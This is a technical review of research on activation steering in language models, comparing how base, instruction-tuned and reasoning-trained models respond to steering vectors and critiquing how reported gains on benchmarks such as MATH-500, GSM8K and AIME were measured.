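This was a light form of distillation applied to a model that was already instruction-tuned, and Ward, Riechers and Shai expect models to learn more from larger datasets. Steering with the LoRA's directions gave inconclusive results. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, when the model tended to write "Wait" very often. The directions may be useful only when their strength is adjusted for each token.

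### What the hybrid borrows from the trained model

In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the trained reasoning model makes that decision at every token, so some of the recovered gap may come from the trained model's ability and not the base model's.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors, applied occasionally, can't carry enough information to specify correct answers. But a rough calculation suggests they could encode a short numerical result, though nowhere near a whole answer. If an answer has 500 tokens, the vectors act on 30 of them (6%), and there are 15 categories, the choice of category can carry up to 30 × log₂ 15 ≈ 117 bits, and the choice of positions up to about 164 more. Nothing in the training encourages the models to use the vectors as a code, however. A more realistic worry is that the vectors signal to the base model when its reasoning has gone wrong.

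The researchers also randomized one part of the hybrid at a time, using the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made both hybrids worse than their unsteered base models. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to 28% for the 32B model and −8% for the 1.5B model.

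The learned directions clearly matter, but they achieve little without the trained model's choices. If reinforcement learning taught the model when to make each move, the hybrid's score isn't a valid lower bound on the base model's latent ability, because latent ability excludes added skills.

Zhang and colleagues measured separately how much it helps to know where to intervene and what to write there. On their 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 13.2% when it began with "Alright". When they used the trained model only to find where the two models disagreed, and had the base model write its own most likely token there instead of sampling one, the score rose to 14.7%. Using the trained model's tokens at those points raised it to 18.4%. They also found that the base model's own confidence was a good guide to where reinforcement learning had changed the predictions most, so the hard part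 was choosing the right token.

By this standard, the hybrid tests elicitation more strictly than swapping tokens does. A stronger model that supplies tokens can supply the decisive words, but steering only pushes the base model in a general direction, so the base model still has to produce those words itself.

An even stricter test is to remove the trained model once the vectors are ready. The fixed vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* worked without it and still recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. Sinii and colleagues' fixed vectors, which never had a trained model to imitate, brought the Qwen2.5-7B base model to 74.1% on MATH-500, close to the hybrid's 75.7% with the same base model. The two experiments used different prompts and grading, so the match is only approximate, but it makes it unlikely that most of the hybrid's improvement came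 from the trained model.

Image generators show a similar result. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted vectors to make base models imitate their reinforcement-trained versions, and recovered 90 to 96% of the gain in reward for six image models. The recovery was just as high on prompts that the base model had failed in three other attempts, though the base model could still solve these prompts 15% of the time.

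### A backtracking direction that only the tuned model uses

A base model can contain a useful direction without responding to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found such a case in the Llama pair whose hybrid recovered almost nothing. The paper studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution and tries something else, often after writing "Wait".

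The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers ran both the base model and the distilled model over these solutions. For each model, they computed a contrastive vector by taking the average activation roughly 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and subtracting the average over all the solutions. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

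Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model greatly increased backtracking, by about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. But neither vector made the *base* model backtrack at any strength tested. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract that often precedes a change of approach, and the distilled model has learned to act on it.

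For this one behaviour, steering efficiency rose from about zero in the base model to well above zero in the tuned one. That contradicts the premise that tuning leaves efficiency unchanged, and it shows how distillation could create new ways for steering to work. We can't tell from this whether steering would solve more problems, because Ward and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" rather than correct answers. They also studied only one pair of models, and even random noise made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

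Qwen may be different. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the base Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of its MATH-500 answers, while its distilled version did so in nearly all of its answers. When they gave the base model the distilled model's solution, cut off just before the distilled model began to reconsider, the base model reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. They report that a contrastive vector could increase or reduce this behaviour in both models.

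The 18.6% figure probably overstates what the base model does by itself, since it was continuing text from a model that reconsiders constantly and would tend to imitate that style. Still, the behaviour evidently wasn't entirely new to Qwen, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen's pretraining covered more of what post-training later brings out.

### Following the prompt instead of memory

Elicitation extends beyond mathematics. Gupta and Gupta's steering vector reproduced 35% of the gain from preference training in an already tuned model. They also compared steering with prompting.

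They used 137 questions that the model could answer from memory, and gave it a prompt that contradicted the remembered fact. The score is the share of answers that contained the prompt's version and not the remembered one:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | .467 | 0% |
| Prompt asking it to follow the context | .555 | 30% |
| Steering, strength 20 | .569 | 35% |
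| Steering, strength 30 | .584 | 40% |
| Prompt and steering | .606 | 48% |
| Preference training | .759 | 100% |

Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. At strength 30, steering disturbed the model's predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed, so the largest gain within that limit was the 35% at strength 20. At that strength, steering corrected about 10% of the answers and made no correct answers wrong.

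Combining prompting with steering tests the argument on a small scale. Steering at strength 20 raised the score by .102 without the prompt and by .051 with it, so the prompt seems to have already elicited about half of what the vector could. But .051 is only 7 questions, and that gain was not statistically significant (p = .118). The experiment is too small to show whether the prompt halved the gain from steering, eliminated it, or left it unchanged.

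Preference training still did far better than prompting and steering together. The vector's direction barely changed during that training, but pushing harder along it didn't produce the rest of the gain. The score peaked at strength 30 and fell to .562 at 40. Either the training also changed something that this direction doesn't capture, or a fixed push is too crude to apply the same change without damaging the answers.

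### Making a base model act as an assistant

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, reports an attempt to use vectors alone to keep a model in the role of an assistant, which is instruction tuning's most obvious effect. Its author froze Qwen3-4B-Base and trained a vector for each of its 36 layers on ordinary instruction-tuning conversations. The vectors contain about 92,000 numbers in total, or 276,000 in the version with vectors at three points in every layer. Training took between 15 minutes and 3 hours on a gaming graphics card.

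The steered model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and came close to the official tuned model in the author's evaluation. Its main weakness was failing to end its turn. The best version managed about six to eight exchanges before it also started writing the user's messages. At three times their trained strength, the vectors tended to produce Spanish text, and above about four times, the model stopped immediately.

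The evaluation had only 25 tasks, many as simple as asking for the capital of France. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers for helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending turns properly, and its grades didn't always match the author's own impressions. Two of the eleven training runs produced gibberish. The result is good evidence that a modern base model needs very little to start acting as an assistant, but none of the tasks measured how well it solves hard problems.

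A contrastive vector gave a weaker effect in older base models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the difference between a tuned model's activations in its default role and its average activations while playing other characters. The researchers added this vector to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful human professions, such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. They conclude that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and adds the idea of being an AI later.

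The Qwen3 vectors did make the model identify itself as an AI. That may be because they were trained on assistant conversations, or because newer pretraining text contains many more examples of AI assistants. If the second explanation is right, recovering more of the gap would partly reflect newer pretraining.

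## Reasoning gains reported in models that were already tuned

Most studies that report better reasoning from steering tested only a tuned model. If a vector raises that model's score from 50% to 55% without teaching it anything new, then tuning left at least 5 points to elicit. But the same method might have raised the base model's score by 2 points or by 40, so the study can't show whether tuning reduced the gain.

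Some of the 5-point gain may also just make up for a poor prompt, decoding method or length limit, which a careful evaluator could have fixed without steering.

### Vectors built from a model's own successes

Højer and colleagues used steering to improve Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on two tests, GSM8K and bAbI. bAbI asks for short deductions, such as what Gertrude is afraid of if she is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves. A vector computed on bAbI improved GSM8K scores almost exactly as much as GSM8K's own vector did, so it can't have worked just by making bAbI's answer words more likely.

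In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the task is to find the total. Without steering, Mistral added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. With steering, it first wrote that half as much was 1 bolt, then answered 3. Mistral could surely halve 2 already, so the steering vector corrected a slip here.

The Pythia base models could do only the easiest task, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", and their gains were slight. Pythia is not Mistral's base model, and the versions tested are much smaller, so the difference in results doesn't show how instruction tuning affects steering. The difference is consistent with the researchers' view that a model has to solve a task some of the time before its own activations can supply a useful vector.

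A model that nearly always succeeds causes the same problem. If a contrastive vector comes from m successes and n failures, its noise is proportional to

√(1/m + 1/n)

With 200 successes and 200 failures, this is 0.10. With 4 of one and 396 of the other, it is 0.50, so the vector is five times as noisy. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports this problem with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model. The method needed 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions, but the model was so accurate on GSM8K that incorrect ones were hard to collect. Tuning can therefore make a contrastive vector noisier just by making failures rare.

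Having plenty of both successes and failures doesn't guarantee a useful vector either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. They then trained classifiers on activations from more than 115,000 of its attempts. By the end of an attempt, the classifiers could predict with good accuracy whether the final answer would be right. Steering along the corresponding directions hardly helped. The best contrastive result fixed 5 of 256 test problems and broke 4 others. Vectors optimized directly to make a correct final answer more likely fixed 5 and broke 3. Results from such a small, specialized model may not apply to large ones, but they match the earlier point that a vector can separate successes from failures without affecting the answer.

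A similar failure occurred in an ordinary instruct model. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) computed a vector pointing from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's own GSM8K solutions towards the dataset's reference solutions. Adding it at test time did not help the original model or a fine-tuned version that scored 59%. Yet reinforcement learning raised the original model to 78%, and Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors had raised even the base version to 74%. The contrastive vector evidently failed because it was a poor vector, not because the model was already near its limit.

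### Choosing the strength on the test questions

Højer and colleagues tried strengths from −3 to 3 on Mistral's test questions, and the best result on GSM8K came at −2.6. Their vector was the main direction of variation among the differences between good and bad examples. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so a negative strength does not necessarily push the model towards failure. They therefore used the test questions to choose the direction of the push as well as its strength.

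The accuracy curve was also jagged, jumping up and down between neighbouring strengths, which suggests that luck contributed to the peak. Suppose a vector changes whether the answer is right on 80 of 400 questions, with improvements and losses equally likely. The net change at one strength will typically be about 9 questions, or 2.2 percentage points, in either direction. An experimenter who tries 30 strengths and reports the best will find an average "gain" of about 4.6 points from a vector that does nothing useful. (Neighbouring strengths usually give similar answers, which reduces the effect, but less so when the curve is jagged.)

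A forum post from a 2025 training programme, *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, makes a much bolder claim on weaker evidence. It used the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and its steering vector was the difference between average activations on reasoning tasks and on memorization tasks. With the vector applied at layer 6, the most effective layer, the steered model reportedly beat the unsteered instruct model on MMLU-Pro's reasoning questions and came close to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 23%.

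This experiment did include a matched base model, but post-training was easy to surpass because it had raised the score by only 3 points, according to the post. The post doesn't give the number of questions. At scores around 20%, it takes about 1,400 questions per model to tell a 3-point difference from chance with reasonable confidence. The author lists the missing checks, including random vectors and a search over steering strengths, and calls the evidence preliminary.

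In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems, chose the layer and strength using 60 others, and then scored each method once on the remaining 280. The positive examples were correct solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the negative ones were the model's own unsteered solutions.

| Model | Unsteered | Prompted | Best steering method | Extra problems solved by steering |
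|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4 | 79.3 | 84.3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.6 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 50.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 2 |

These gains are much smaller than most in this literature, and even so they are slightly overstated, because each comes from whichever of several steering methods scored best on the test itself. Gemma's 2 extra problems could easily be due to chance. Llama solved one more problem with a written instruction than with the best vector.

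The same settings gave mixed results on other math benchmarks. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, no method improved Qwen's score, but one raised Llama's from 10 correct answers to 14. That method lowered Llama's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 2 to 1.

Steering can also lower scores sharply when its strength isn't tuned. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B Instruct with three supposed reasoning features at one fixed strength. The model's AIME score was 26.7% without steering and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% with the three features. Its GPQA score fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. Weaker steering might have done less harm, so this small experiment doesn't show that the model had no room to improve.

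### Steering toward shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions and often check their work or change approach along the way, but much of this checking changes nothing. Several groups have tried to reduce it with a steering vector. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each model solve 1,000 training problems and sorted the paragraphs of the solutions by keyword. Paragraphs starting with "Wait" counted as reflection, those starting with "Alternatively" as a change of approach, and those with no such keyword as ordinary work. The vector is the average activation for ordinary work minus the average for the other two kinds, and SEAL adds it at every paragraph break.

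The main results used greedy decoding, but an appendix reports the same tests with sampling, averaged over three runs. MATH-500 has 500 problems, and the version of LiveCodeBench used has 400 programming tasks.

| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Greedy, unsteered | Greedy, steered | Sampled, unsteered | Sampled, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 67.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 81.6 |
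| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 18.5 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 7B, LiveCodeBench | 44.5 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

For the 1.5B model on MATH-500, the gain from steering falls from 11 points with greedy decoding to 1.7 with sampling. In three of the four rows, sampling without steering scores higher than greedy decoding with steering, probably because greedy decoding can trap these models in loops of rechecking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that steering helps the models escape these loops, but so does a little randomness. With the Qwen2.5 base models, greedy decoding instead raised the starting score, so neither decoding method is a fair default for every model.

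The 7B model's 6.6-point gain on code persists under sampling and is harder to dismiss. However, the steering layer and strength came from experiments on the same benchmarks, which may have inflated all of these gains somewhat.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) improved how SEAL finds its examples. The researchers took 541 points where a keyword marked reflection or a change of approach and had the model continue from each one ten times. At 93% of these points, the model did not reliably repeat the behavior. By using only the reliable points and removing some question-specific content from the vector, they raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score from 60.8% to 78.4%. They chose the steering strength on separate questions.

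The low starting score is again the main reason for the large gain. Zhuang and colleagues used greedy decoding and capped answers at 4,096 tokens. The same unsteered model had averaged 4,526 tokens per solution in the greedy SEAL test. The cap probably cut off many solutions before the final answer, and shorter reasoning let more of them finish. Even the steered score is below the 79.9% the unsteered model reached with sampling. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026), which develops a more elaborate version of SEAL, also uses greedy decoding for its unsteered models, so its comparisons need the same caution.

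Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, avoided these problems by sampling the answers and choosing the steering strength on separate questions. The steering vector comes from a single solution by Qwen3-1.7B. At points where the model was about to express doubt about its work, a second network described the activation in words. Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would continue without the doubt, and a third network turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The vector is the average difference between these two sets of activations, and Vitenko also converted it for use in larger models.

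| Qwen3 model | 400 MATH problems, unsteered | Change with steering | 128 competition problems, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.2 | −2.1 | 50.0 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 97.8 | −0.1 | 72.7 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 99.0 | −0.6 | 76.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 99.2 | −0.8 | 83.4 | −5.6 |

Steering shortened solutions to the MATH problems by 30–35% but didn't make any model more accurate. SEAL also lowered accuracy, by about 1.8 points, when Vitenko ran it on the 1.7B model with 400 MATH problems. The losses were largest on the hardest problems. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model lost nothing at the easiest level and 8.2 points at the hardest.

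Some of the apparently redundant checking is therefore probably useful. In another test, Vitenko interrupted the 1.7B model after it gave the same answer four times in a row. Returning that answer scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model keep thinking, so the model often corrected itself even after it seemed to have settled on an answer.

An instruction to be concise elicited a gain in accuracy that this kind of steering missed, which suggests that the model still had room to improve. On the 322 GSM8K questions the model had not solved reliably before, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.6 points, although the margin of error almost reaches zero. Vitenko's vector left accuracy about the same.

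Long reasoning seems mostly wasted on easy questions. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used steering to shorten answers to MMLU and the easiest MATH-500 problems without reducing accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used steering to make distilled models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more or less often on 50 new tasks. Like the later backtracking study, it measured behaviour but not accuracy, so it doesn't show that doing any of these more often helps.

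### Steering answers about false beliefs

A higher score can also come from a bias that happens to suit the questions. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) studied this with a classic test from child psychology. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it. The first character should look in the old place if they didn't see the move (a false belief) and in the new place if they did (a true belief).

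The researchers used 192 versions of 12 such stories. Half had an explicit cue, such as "X thinks the book is in the", and half had an implicit one, such as "X goes to get the book from the". They computed a contrastive vector between the explicit and implicit versions for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a predecessor of Olmo 3. When testing each story, they used a vector built from only the other 11.

| Type of question | Adding the "think" vector | Subtracting it |
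|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | Improves accuracy | Lowers it |
| False belief, explicit | Lowers it from near the maximum | Lowers it |
| True belief, implicit | Lowers it | Improves it |
| True belief, explicit | Little effect | Improves it |

Across the full table, the vector seems mostly to make the model favour the old location, which is right for false beliefs and wrong for true ones. An experimenter who had tested only implicit false beliefs would have concluded that the vector improved the model's understanding of other minds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this tendency from ordinary language, where people often write "X thinks" when X is mistaken.

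The unsteered base model had a strong bias the other way on implicit questions. It answered 4% of false-belief questions and 100% of true-belief questions correctly, so it nearly always named the object's real location. Across the 17 models in the study, instruction tuning partly corrected the weakness on implicit false beliefs, but reasoning training made it worse. So later training doesn't always leave less for steering to improve, and it may create a new weakness for steering to correct. Since the researchers steered only the instruct model, we don't know whether the base model would have gained more from steering.

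### Bad defaults, format and new ability

A cheaper change to the unsteered model can often reproduce much of a reported gain:

| Model and test | Unsteered | Steered | Alternative without steering | Source of layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, greedy | 67.0 | 78.0 | Sampling: 79.9 | The test benchmarks |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, 4,096-token limit | 60.8 | 78.4 | Prompt asking for less reflection: 67.2 | Strength from separate questions |
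| QwQ-32B, LiveCodeBench, sampled | 76.2 | 82.8 | Making words like "wait" less likely: 81.5 | The test benchmarks |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 280 MATH-500 problems | 48.6 | 51.8 | Prompt: 52.1 | 60 separate problems |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | Prompt: 20.0 | 60 separate problems |

Most of the large gains come from correcting a bad default, such as getting stuck in a loop of checks. These defaults leave steering real room to improve a model, but that room can disappear when an evaluator changes the decoding method. Some defaults are harder to correct. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models to judge a syllogism by its logical form, regardless of its content. Step-by-step reasoning did worse than steering in every case, by 12% to 64% in relative terms. Steering came close to fine-tuning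 for Qwen and Gemma, and did better than fine-tuning for Mistral 7B.

Much of Zhuang and colleagues' gain probably comes from fixing the form of answers, because a solution cut off at the token limit has no final answer to grade. The same may explain part of the forum experiment's result, since a 1-billion-parameter base model can easily lose marks by answering in the wrong form. Neither study separates these failures from wrong reasoning. The single word "To" helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B so much that it is worth checking for such effects before concluding that a vector improved a model's mathematics.

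There is much less evidence that steering lets a tuned model solve problems it otherwise never solves. Qwen3-8B's rise on AIME 2024 from 3 correct answers to 8 is weak evidence of this, because the prompt alone brought it to 6. In Vitenko's tests, the same model solved 73% of a set of competition problems that included AIME 2024, without steering. Cai, Hu and colleagues' setup probably gave the model much less room to reason, so even with steering it performed far below its ability.

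None of these studies checks whether the unsteered model could solve the same problems if given many attempts, so the vectors may only have made an existing ability more reliable. If a model failed a problem in all of 64 unsteered attempts and then solved it regularly with steering, that would be much better evidence that the vector had elicited an ability that ordinary sampling could not.

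## Whether tuned models respond less to the same push

A tuned model may gain little from steering because the vector hardly changes what it writes, even if tuning has left some ability to elicit. Researchers can study this without testing ability by steering models toward things that any of them can do, such as mentioning carrots or answering in lower case. They measure *responsiveness*, or how much a given push changes the output. Tuned models responded less than untuned ones in one large comparison and more in several others, and which kind responds more can depend on how strong the push is.

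### Steering toward 60 concepts

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts, including animals, colours, jobs and vegetables. For every concept, they compared each model's activations on 400 sentences about it with its activations on sentences about other concepts.

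They used three steering methods. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues had developed for truthfulness, takes its direction from a classifier. Contrastive activation addition uses an ordinary contrastive vector. Linear AcT learns a linear map that moves activations from unrelated sentences to where activations from the concept's sentences usually lie.

The steered models then answered short prompts that leave the topic open, such as "Tell a story" and "Describe a place". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A larger model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the prompt. The researchers also rated about 1,200 continuations themselves, and their concept scores matched the larger model's 84% of the time.

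Steering made the base models write about the concepts, but it often made the text worse. SmolLM3, steered toward carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The steered instruct models scored barely above the unsteered ones, and most of their continuations were indistinguishable from unsteered text. A prompt such as "You are an expert of carrots" worked well, so the instruct models could write about the concepts, but the vectors failed to make them do it.

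The difference was smaller when the aim was to remove toxic language. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts that provoke such language and steered them toward harmless text. The instruct models' answers usually became at least slightly less toxic, and steering worked better than prompting or fine-tuning. One possible reason is that developers already train instruct models to avoid toxic language, so the vector pushes in the same direction as the training.

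### One strength for every model

Macocco and colleagues report no search over steering strength for either the base or the instruct models, which is an important gap in this comparison. In the appendix, they describe a search for good settings only for the fine-tuning baseline, in which they varied the learning rate, the dropout and the size of the added matrices. They recommend a search over steering strength for future work.

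The push wasn't exactly the same either, because each model's vector came from its own activations. The instruct models read the training sentences inside a chat template, as replies to "Tell me something", while the base models read them as plain text. The researchers don't describe scaling the vectors to the same length relative to the activations they change, so an instruct model may have received a weaker push.

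The fluency scores suggest that the instruct models could have tolerated stronger steering. Their fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, while the successfully steered base models lost a good deal of theirs. A fairer test would increase the strength until both versions lost the same amount of fluency, then compare how often the concept appeared. The experiment shows that instruct models respond less at the chosen settings, but not that they would respond less at the best setting for each model, which is what matters for efficiency.

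### Switching from one tool to another

Tool choice gives the opposite result. Models that act as agents call tools, such as a weather lookup or flight booking, by writing the tool's name and some arguments. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a model's activations just before it wrote the tool's name and averaged them over two or three requests for each tool. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a contrastive vector from the first tool to the second. They added this vector once, at the last layer, and checked whether the model now called the second tool.

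The table gives the share of tool pairs where steering switched the call, with the instruct model first and the base model second. A call counts as switched if the first token matches the target's name.

| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline tools | Retail tools | ToolBench tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 / 48 | 94 / 60 | 76 / 60 | 100 / 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 / 55 | 90 / 53 | 80 / 93 | 100 / 33 |
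| Gemma 3 27B | 100 / 84 | 77 / 97 | 80 / 83 | 100 / 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 / 66 | 80 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 50 |

The instruct models switched more often in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The base models matched or beat them only on the airline and retail tools, where most figures come from 30 pairs. On the invented tools, which give 210 pairs, the instruct models stayed ahead under a stricter rule that requires the full name. Gemma 3 4B reached 56% after tuning, up from 27% before.

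Base models are also worse at calling tools, but that doesn't explain the gap in how they respond to steering. Without steering, the Gemma 3 4B base model named the right tool for two thirds of the pairs, and the instruct model did so for 93%. Among pairs where the unsteered call was right, steering switched 26% of the base model's calls and 58% of the instruct model's.

Wu and colleagues also varied the strength. Here is the share of 20 pairs that switched in Gemma 3 4B:

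| Strength α | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base | 5% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 75% | 65% |

At α = 1, the vector moves the activation the full distance between the two tools' averages. The instruct model switched tools suddenly, just above α = 0.5. The base model began switching at a lower α, switched more gradually, and got worse when pushed hard. Testing only at α = 0.5 would therefore suggest that tuning had made the model impossible to steer, while testing only at α = 0.7 would suggest the opposite. Macocco and colleagues' instruct models may have been on the flat part of a similar curve, but nobody has checked.

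### Explaining by analogy

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) tested a style of writing, explanation by analogy, instead of a single choice. The steering vector is the average activation on prompts such as "Explain bar codes using an analogy" minus the average on prompts such as "Explain bar codes technically". Xu computed it for seven pairs of base and instruct models, searched every layer for the best place to add it, and applied it to prompts that asked for a plain technical explanation.

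Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and whether they addressed the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low if any of them is low. The two middle columns come from the 100 prompts Xu used to choose the layer, and the last two come from 300 separate test prompts.

| Pair | Base, steered | Instruct, steered | Instruct, unsteered (test) | Instruct, steered (test) |
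|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 3.04 | 3.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 3.18 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.97 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.02 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.98 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.98 | 3.28 |

Xu computed an analogy vector for every base model, but in the Gemma base models it had no useful effect at any layer. The Qwen base models came much closer to their instruct versions. Xu's explanation is that Alibaba mixes instruction data into pretraining and Google kept it out of Gemma 2's, so the Qwen base models had already learned to act on the direction. If so, instruction tuning would make a model more responsive, and some "base" models would already have part of that benefit.

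The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear in the table, because they don't show how much steering raised them. Xu gives no unsteered score for the base models. The steered Qwen2.5 14B base model scored 3.05, but its instruct version scored 2.98 without steering, so we can't tell how much of the 3.05 came from the vector.

For Gemma, a low score was almost guaranteed. The base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question, whatever Xu did. Even with a perfect 5 for analogy and for fluency, the overall score could not have exceeded

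3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) ≈ 2.4

Xu acknowledges that a base model's general failure to follow instructions is hard to separate from a failure to respond to this particular vector.

The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the vector doesn't depend on the model answering the question. In Gemma 2 9B, it reached 0.094 after tuning and never exceeded 0.018 in the base model, so the vector moved the base model's predictions less. But it was only 0.004 in the Qwen2.5 32B instruct model, which Xu interprets as a sign that the model already uses the direction. If a low value can mean that the direction has either no connection to the output or a complete one, we can't use it to tell which is true of a model.

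Xu also compared the directions of the base and instruct vectors. Their highest cosine similarity across all combinations of layers was 0.94–0.97 in Qwen and 0.37–0.66 in Gemma. But at the layer that worked best for the instruct model, the similarity was 0.17–0.46 in Qwen and 0.31–0.55 in Gemma, so the clear difference between the families disappears.

### Borrowing the tuned model's vector

A base model may respond poorly to steering because the vector computed from its own activations is bad. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, using format instructions such as answering in JSON or only in lower case. Their vector is the average difference between a model's activations on requests with the instruction and on the same requests without it. A program checks whether the answer follows the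 format, so the result doesn't depend on a judge or on how well the model answers the question.

They also had a good way to set the strength. Let u be the vector scaled to length 1, and let z be the average position along u when the prompt contains the instruction. For a new activation x, the added amount is

c = z − x · u

If the average position is 12 and the new activation is at 4, the method adds 8u. If the prompt already contains the instruction and the activation is at 11, it adds only 1u. The push therefore adapts to each model and prompt, which avoids much of the problem with a single fixed strength.

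Four instruct models responded clearly to steering. With no instruction in the prompt, they met the format requirement about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction, they already met the requirement 60–90% of the time, and steering improved two of the four.

Stolfo and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using vectors from either the base model itself or its instruct version. The instruct vectors improved both base models. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. The researchers don't report the same advantage for the 9B model.

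These are two of the base models that Xu found unresponsive. They evidently can respond to a good vector when the measure doesn't require a sensible answer. A base model hasn't learned to act on instructions, so its activations may change little when an instruction appears in the prompt, and a vector computed from the average change would then be mostly noise. This could also explain some of the apparent unresponsiveness of base models in the analogy and tool studies, because both computed each model's vector from its own activations.

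Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for mathematics. In the base models, vectors trained on the instruct models worked much worse than those trained on the base models. Training can find a useful direction even where comparing two prompts can't, so the base models had less to gain from the instruct models' vectors.

### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

All of these studies compare a base model with a finished instruct model, so they cannot show what each stage of post-training does. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, examined these stages using the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The base model is developed into both a chat model, whose training includes safety data, and a reasoning model, whose final training rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and code.

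Clark's method trains small rotations of the model's weight matrices, so it is not activation steering in the usual sense. The training uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest. Clark then applied the rotations in each direction and asked the model yes-or-no questions about everyday moral dilemmas. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, rewards answers that change in the intended direction, subtracts changes in the wrong direction, and penalizes changes on control questions, such as whether to choose blue or red.

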